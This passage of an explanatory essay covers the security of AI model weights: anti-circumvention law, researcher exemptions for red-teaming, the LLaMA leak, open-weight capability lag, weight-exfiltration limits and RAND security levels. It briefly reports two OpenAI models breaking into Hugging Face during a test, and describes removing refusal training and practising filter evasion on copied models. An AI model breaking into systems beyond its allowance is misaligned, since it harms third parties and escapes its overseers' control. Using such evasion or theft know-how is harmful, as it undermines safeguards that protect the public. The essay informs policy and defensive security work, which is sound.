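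Two weeks before his post about Chrome, Hanff had made a similar complaint about Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for its Claude models. He found that the Mac version wrote a small settings file into the folders of seven browsers, including some that Anthropic said it did not support. The file gave three browser extensions advance permission to communicate with a program outside the browser. Hanff had installed none of the extensions, and the application wrote the file again each time it started.

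Hanff overstated the problem by calling this spyware. The 411-byte file approves a connection but doesn't monitor anyone, and the connection can't be used unless the extension is installed. But the file would let an extension reach outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web software away from the rest of the computer, and a user might reasonably want to approve that first.

Hanff sent Anthropic a formal demand to stop on 21 April and complained to Malta's data protection regulator six days later. In a summary beside That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law*, he accused Anthropic of ignoring his findings. The regulator passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart because Anthropic's European users deal with an Irish subsidiary. According to emails Hanff published on That Privacy Guy, the Maltese regulator declined to investigate the ePrivacy part because Maltese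 law covered only companies established in Malta, and it advised him to take that part to Ireland himself. Hanff doubted that Ireland would investigate something stored on a computer in Malta. If he is right, no regulator will enforce some users' right to be asked.

### How the law protects a weak lock

Hanff could examine both files without breaking any lock. A researcher who has to decrypt a file first may run into anti-circumvention law.

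The American version, section 1201, covers any measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies, regardless of its strength, if people ordinarily need a key or process authorised by the copyright owner to reach the work. In 2000 film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting a program that unscrambled DVDs. The defendants argued that such a weak cipher could not be effective. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this argument because the law would then protect only unbreakable measures, which need legal protection least.

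A missing lock is different from a weak one. In 2004 an appeals court ruled against the printer maker Lexmark, partly because anyone who bought one of its printers could read the disputed program directly from the printer's memory. The court compared this to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front.

A developer who encrypts a model but ships the key in the same app probably has a lock that the law recognises, even if a researcher can open it in an hour. A readable file has no such lock, so developers have a reason to add one even when they know it is weak.

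Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify, because American copyright requires a human author and a training procedure sets the weights. The program that runs the model normally does qualify, so section 1201 might apply to a lock that covers both the program and the weights.

### Exemptions for researchers

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing copy protection. Felten and Halderman applied for an exemption after the CD episode. In November 2006 the Librarian allowed people to bypass the protection on CDs they had lawfully bought if that protection created or exploited security flaws in personal computers. They could do so only to test, investigate or correct those flaws in good faith.

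The exemption came a year after the recall, and a similar one for video games replaced it in 2010. Since 2015 a broader exemption has allowed good-faith security research on many kinds of software, and the Librarian of Congress renewed it in 2024. None of these exemptions allows anyone to distribute tools for bypassing a lock.

In the 2024 round, the Copyright Office also considered an exemption for research into bias, harmful outputs and other failings of generative AI. The US Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protecting such research, while groups representing copyright owners opposed the exemption. The Office agreed that the research was important but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice. The Office found that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms, such as their power to suspend accounts, and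 not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have removed that power.

This is convincing for models on a developer's servers, where sending a prompt usually bypasses no lock, but less so for an encrypted model on a phone. The existing exemption would probably cover a researcher looking for a flaw that lets attackers in, but perhaps not one testing whether a filter blocks one dialect more often than another. The next exemptions are due in October 2027. In August 2024, a federal appeals court rejected the argument of the cryptographer Matthew Green and the engineer Andrew Huang that section 1201 violates freedom of speech on its face.

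Companies have a reasonable case for legal protection. If every lock on a customer's device can eventually be opened, the threat of a lawsuit may be the only thing that deters a rival business, which can be found and has money to lose. A broad exemption for researchers would also encourage copyists to claim they are doing research, and a developer cannot take back a model once it is public. When a model runs on a company's servers, someone who sends it thousands of harmful prompts as a test looks much like someone who intends harm.

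The researchers answer that a company should not be able to choose who finds its mistakes. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, and warned that they could lose access. One of them, Marco Figueroa, managed a programme at Mozilla that rewards people for finding flaws in AI, and complained that the warning hindered his safety work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, and protect them from unfair suspension. This would leave the ban on commercial copying in place, so it answers most of the companies' objections, but someone would have to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher.

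### What inspection gives, and to whom

Safety components make the conflict harder to resolve, because the same access helps both researchers and attackers. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one harmless message in 10,000. An outsider would need to test about 30,000 harmless messages to have a 95% chance of seeing one mistake. At 1,000 requests a day, this would take a month. With a copy of the filter on an ordinary computer, it might take minutes. An attacker looking for a harmful message that the filter lets through would get the same speedup.

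In 2021 Apple planned to have iPhones compare photographs with a list of known images of child abuse before uploading them to iCloud. A model called NeuralHash would reduce each photograph to a short code, so that slightly altered copies still matched. That August a developer rebuilt NeuralHash from files already in Apple's operating systems, and within a day people had produced two different pictures with the same code.

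This mattered to anyone who feared a false accusation. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that a second, secret check on its servers would catch false matches. The second check was a good defence against false alarms but not against evasion, because a photograph that the phone failed to match would never reach it. Apple's only defence against people who altered an illegal picture until it no longer matched was the secrecy of a model that it planned to run on its customers' phones. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, after wider objections about surveillance.

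If a filter stays hidden, outsiders can still test it with their own examples, but they will miss mistakes they did not think to look for. They will also find it hard to tell whether the company has quietly widened what the filter blocks. If the company publishes the filter, attackers can practise on their own copy, and defenders lose time. The company can avoid some of this loss by sharing the file only with selected researchers under an agreement, but the public then has to trust its choice of researchers.

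### Whether users mind

Nobody seems to have published a survey or usage figures that show whether the Chrome or Claude Desktop disputes changed users' trust. Hanff told the Maltese regulator that his stories had attracted half a million reads, but that measures attention rather than trust. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did Google Chrome silently install a 4GB AI model on users’ devices?* noted that many users never had the file. Many who did have it presumably never found out.

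Chrome's share of the browser market would be a poor measure of lost trust even if it fell, because users who dislike the model can switch it off and keep the browser. Music fans who distrusted Sony BMG's discs, by contrast, had to avoid buying them. The number of people who have switched off the model would be better evidence, but Google does not seem to have published it.

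## How much safety does an obstructed model file buy?

A record label loses at most a sale when someone makes an unauthorised copy of a song. The developer of a copied AI model can lose sales too, but a capable enough model can also help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons, and the victims may never have used the model. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for advanced AI that would treat the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one had yet used them to do harm.

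Commercial loss adds up over many customers, so a lock that stops most of them from copying can prevent most of the loss. The record labels reasoned this way about ordinary buyers who wanted to copy a CD for a friend. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the danger from a model file, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster, and a weak lock stops the least capable people first. A weak lock could still prevent some harm, since AI may help unskilled people most, but only until somebody who gets past it posts an unlocked copy for the others.

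Copying most of the small models in phone apps raises only the commercial question, since a model that identifies plants, for example, doesn't help anyone do harm. Safety filters and identity checks are exceptions, because an attacker can use a copy to practise getting past them.

### What a developer loses along with the file

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has several ways to deal with misuse, nearly all of which depend on requests passing through those servers.

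| Safety measure | While only the developer has the file | After a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can search requests for signs of misuse, including patterns that build up over weeks | The developer sees nothing that people do with the copy |
| Filters | Separate software blocks harmful requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy can leave the filters out |
| Account bans | The developer can shut out a user who breaks the rules | The copy works without an account |
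| Updates | The developer can correct a fault for every user at once | The faulty version keeps working |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop offering the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes these losses as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 study of open-weight models, which anyone may download. It adds that this permanence also helps honest users, who can run a model privately, adapt it to their work, and rely on it without worrying that a company will change or discontinue it.

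An incident at Anthropic shows the value of keeping the model file private. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. If the contractors had taken the weights, that response would have come about two weeks too late. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that Anthropic heard about the contractors from an outside tip, so the containment can't be credited to its own monitoring.

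That headline refers to a worse failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons blocked nothing in the traffic from these contractors, about 50,000 people. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped them from recording what they would have caught. Keeping the file makes safety measures possible but doesn't ensure that they are working. Keeping it did at least let Anthropic review the conversations it had kept, where it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

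Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This safeguard is stored in the weights, so it is copied along with the file, but someone who has the weights can change them with further training, which AISI notes is often easy. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, but this hardly slowed them down.

### The leak of LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The second smallest beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth of its size. Researchers who wanted the weights had to apply and agree to use them only for non-commercial research, and Meta considered each application separately.

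Approved applicants received ordinary, readable files, so the application form was the only obstacle. On 3 March, a week after Meta announced LLaMA, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Another person proposed adding the link to Meta's page for the LLaMA code, saying this would save the company bandwidth. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already passed them on.

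The form probably had little chance of preventing a leak. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. Suppose it approved only 1,000 people, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the files on. The chance of a leak would still have been about 63%. Meta could have marked each copy to identify the recipient, which might have made people more careful, but it could not have recalled the files after a leak.

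Within ten days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had turned the same model into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. The Stanford team had permission to use LLaMA, but its result showed how cheaply someone could change the behaviour of a model that others had paid to train.

In June 2023 two US senators asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of a leak. Nobody seems to have traced any serious harm to the LLaMA leak, but this is only mildly reassuring because the models were weak by today's standards. The form had kept the files private for a week, and in July, less than five months after the leak, Meta released a better successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

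### How a model differs from a song

LLaMA spread much as music had on Napster, but a model is harder to use than a song. The four LLaMA models had about 117 billion parameters in total. At two bytes per parameter, the files took up about 235 GB, as much as nearly 60,000 songs of 4 MB each. The largest models are now far bigger. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, says it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 TB at one byte each.

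Running a stolen model of that size takes much more expensive equipment than playing a stolen song, which any phone can do. An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used in AI data centres, has 80 GB of memory, so it would take 35 of them to hold the weights alone. This keeps casual users and most hobbyists from running such a model at home. It is a much smaller obstacle to a criminal group that can rent or break into computers, and no obstacle to a state. One person with enough hardware could also sell access to people without it.

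Models also go out of date much faster than songs. People still buy music from 1975. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less (*Open-weight models*). A stolen model therefore loses most of its commercial value within a year or two, because customers can get something better.

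The danger does not fade in the same way. A model that can help someone attack a power grid this year will still be able to do so in 2030, unless the grid's defences have improved. It may become more dangerous, since people keep finding ways to get better results from old models. A lock that lasted a year might therefore protect a developer's business but leave everyone else exposed to the danger.

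### How far behind the free models are

Keeping a model file secret adds little safety if people can download another model that is nearly as good. Researchers measure the gap as a lag, the number of months open-weight models take to match the ability of closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged four months since January on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

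The lag in hacking ability matters more for safety, and it seems to be slightly longer. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, and on longer simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

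The measured lag depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions, or very similar ones, end up in models' training data.

Half a year is a long time at the current rate of progress. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also estimated that open-weight models lag the best closed models by about 5.7 months, which would mean they can handle tasks about half as long.

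CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. AISI cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April. The measurements don't support the view, published on the blog rud.is, that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. They also don't support a June Lawfare column, which went further and argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot.

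A thief who stole one of the best closed models would therefore gain about half a year over someone who used a free one. If the thief posted the file, everyone would gain that half year. The estimate also depends on companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot continuing to release their weights. If they stopped, keeping the best models secret would keep others behind for longer.

### Can AI do the tedious work?

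Obstruction works by making an attack tedious. A person has to read unfamiliar code, work out what each part does and try one idea after another, and most people give up or never start. Tedium does not deter AI models, and they are cheap to run. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

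The most direct evidence concerns models that developers have converted into program code. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) combined a language model with ordinary analysis software to turn such programs back into models. The researchers recovered nearly identical copies from 88 programs. From another eight, which contained models whose weights had been rounded to save space, they recovered working but less exact copies with an average accuracy of 72%. The method required no advance knowledge of the models. But the researchers had made the programs with standard tools, so the results do not show how well the method would work if a developer deliberately tried to thwart it.

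*Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (Ferrari, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could tell if an Android app's code had been disguised, and by what method. On real apps from Google Play, the models scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. They easily recognised renamed parts of a program but had more trouble with indirect calls between parts. An analyst has to recognise a disguise before removing it, though removing it is much harder.

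In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a more worrying result from outside the field of model files. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, worked backwards from these fixes to the flaws and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases before the updates reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Such analysis used to take experts long enough that people had time to update.

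Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long an AI model takes to extract a protected model from an app. Sun and colleagues needed only hours per app by hand in 2020, so AI could not save much time on each one. It is more likely to reduce the skill required and make it practical to try thousands of apps instead of a few dozen. AI could also help developers somewhat, by letting them change how they disguise their model files more often. It does not help an attacker break a good cipher without the key.

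### Which attackers a delay stops

Easily broken protection can be worthwhile if it lasts while the product is most valuable, if there is no free substitute, and if it does little harm to honest users. Only the first condition depends much on who the attacker is. The table gives rough judgements of how long software obstruction alone would hold. For the large model, it assumes the developer has installed the file on a customer's own servers, without a secure chip.

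| Attacker | Small model in a phone app | Leading model on a customer's server |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Stopped until somebody posts the file or a tool | Stopped, and could not run the model anyway |
| Skilled hobbyist | Delayed by hours or days | Has no access to the server, unless employed there |
| Criminal group | Delayed by hours, but interested mainly in identity checks and similar models | Perhaps delayed by weeks after getting into the server |
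| State | Hardly delayed, and rarely interested | Hardly delayed, and strongly interested |

For a small phone model, the delay is usually too short. A developer would like to keep rivals from copying the model until the next version comes out, which might take a year, but a skilled person needs only hours to copy it. If the model does something common, such as detecting faces, rivals can also find a free one that works about as well. Encryption is still a sensible precaution for a model trained on private data, because it costs little and rarely bothers honest users, but the developer should not rely on it where its failure would matter.

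A leading model has no free substitute for about half a year, so keeping it secret is worth much more. But software obstruction would have to last for those months against the attackers with the most money and patience, and it probably wouldn't. This is why no developer seems to rely on that alone for its best models. Google, for example, adds secure chips when it installs Gemini in customers' buildings.

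### Time to prepare

A delay can also help people unconnected to the developer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period between a dangerous ability's arrival in the best models and its spread to everyone an "adaptation buffer". She thinks society should use this time to strengthen its defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case for adapting to dangerous abilities as well as trying to restrict them.

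Toner was replying to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. She objects that although the cost of the best model keeps rising, the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on access to some level of AI ability would become just as intrusive and would still fail.

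So she favours limited delays. Companies can keep their newest models private for a time, and researchers can try to predict dangerous abilities earlier, which gives everyone else more notice. Meanwhile, governments could help power and water companies improve their computer security, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. (Toner offers these as illustrations, not expert recommendations.)

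A theft can cut this period short. If everyone gets the ability either when the file leaks or when an open-weight model catches up, then

adaptation buffer = the shorter of (time until a leak, open-weight lag).

If free models lag six months behind, a lock that lasts three weeks leaves three weeks to prepare, while one that lasts ten years leaves only six months, because free models will have caught up by then. Security therefore has to outlast the lag, and anything beyond that protects the developer's business more than it protects the public. This calculation assumes that the thief posts the file. If a state steals a model and keeps it secret, the time to prepare is shorter only against that state.

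People disagree about how well defenders can use the time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. He thinks companies should not release dangerous abilities openly at all.

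ORF Middle East, a think tank, criticises how companies use the delay. They give a few hundred approved organisations early access to their best hacking models, but nobody can predict who will need that access. In July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, a model it could simply download. The think tank concludes that open-weight models may be the only realistic defence for most countries and companies in the near future.

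An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports Toner's priorities. It argues that restricting access is brittle because it relies on one barrier, while better defences spread protection across society. That seems right as a long-term plan. In the short term, restrictions and defences depend on each other, because people need time to build the defences. Six months is enough for a company to update its software and check its passwords, but not for a hospital to replace old equipment that no longer receives updates.

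Toner acknowledges much of this. She does not expect the approach to work if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, and she worries that a new technique could suddenly increase the danger from models that everyone already has. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, so it doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control.

### Slow exits from the developer's own machines

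An obstacle that only delays an attacker is much more useful on a machine the developer controls than on one the attacker owns. A phone's owner can work on a protected file for a month without anyone noticing. An intruder in a developer's data centre risks discovery the whole time, and the developer can disconnect the machine as soon as somebody raises the alarm.

Limits on outgoing data are an especially effective obstacle for the largest models because bigger files take longer to copy. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" and listed such limits among its security measures. Copying out a 2 TB file would take about 23 days at 1 MB per second, compared with about 33 minutes at 1 GB per second.

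| File | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 1 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song | 4 MB | 4 seconds | Less than 0.01 seconds |
| Gemini Nano, the model in Chrome | 4 GB | 67 minutes | 4 seconds |
| All four LLaMA models | 235 GB | 2.7 days | 4 minutes |
| A leading model | 2 TB | 23 days | 33 minutes |

A long transfer gives the developer many chances to notice it. If the security team has a 20% chance of spotting the transfer on any given day, the chance of it going unnoticed for 23 days is 0.8<sup>23</sup>, or about 0.6%. A thief caught halfway would have half a model, which is much less useful than half a song. The same limit would hardly protect a small model like Gemini Nano, which somebody could copy in a couple of hours.

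The limit has weaknesses. A thief could shrink the file by rounding the weights, as developers often do to save memory. Cutting it to a quarter of its size would reduce the 23 days to less than six. Someone inside the building might carry the data out on a disk. The limit must also leave room for the model's answers. A service that sends a billion answers a day, at 2,000 characters each, sends 2 TB of text, as much as the whole model, so a simple cap on total traffic would have to be too loose to stop a theft. The limit works only if the developer keeps the weights on machines with little other outgoing traffic, or can distinguish answers from other data.

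Anthropic combines the obstructed model file with other obstacles. A second employee must approve access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and privileged users have to log in again every hour. These obstacles work because the person they are meant to stop doesn't own the machine. A determined owner could switch them all off.

### RAND's five levels

How much security is enough depends again on the attacker. RAND defined five security levels for model weights, one for each of its five classes of attacker. A developer reaches a level if its defences can probably stop the matching class. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains that RAND also estimated how feasible each method of attack would be for each class.

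Developers do not publish where they stand on this scale, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. But Anthropic has listed the attackers that its protections are meant to stop, which allows a rough comparison.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop | Does Anthropic say it aims to stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| 2 | Capable individuals looking for an opportunity | Yes |
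| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Criminal groups, yes; insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights, no |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | No |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | No |

By this comparison Anthropic is close to level 3. This placement rests on the company's own description of its aims, and no outsider has published a test of whether it meets them. According to rud.is, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet withstand states with the most advanced methods. OpenAI and Google do not seem to have claimed otherwise.

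The developers know that this is not enough. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's current safety policy recommends level 4 for the whole industry. RAND thought that level 5 was not yet achievable, and that a developer would need help from the national security community to reach it.

In a roadmap updated in May 2026, Anthropic said it hopes to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It also considered running its research on networks cut off from the internet, but doubted that this was feasible within one or two years, when it expects very powerful AI may arrive. It promised to keep its protections at least as strict as they are now, but did not promise that they would work against future attackers.

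The August report gave reasons to expect the problem to get harder. Developers keep adding data centres, some of them run by companies with weaker security, and AI is improving attackers' methods faster than most defenders can respond. The incentive to steal is also growing, because as developers check and monitor their customers more closely and make distillation harder, people who want an unrestricted model have fewer alternatives to stealing the file.

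A rival may not need the model file if it can steal the methods that let a developer build a better model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, studied the theft of this know-how. Unlike weights, it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some of it can be passed on in a short conversation, which no limit on outgoing data would slow down.
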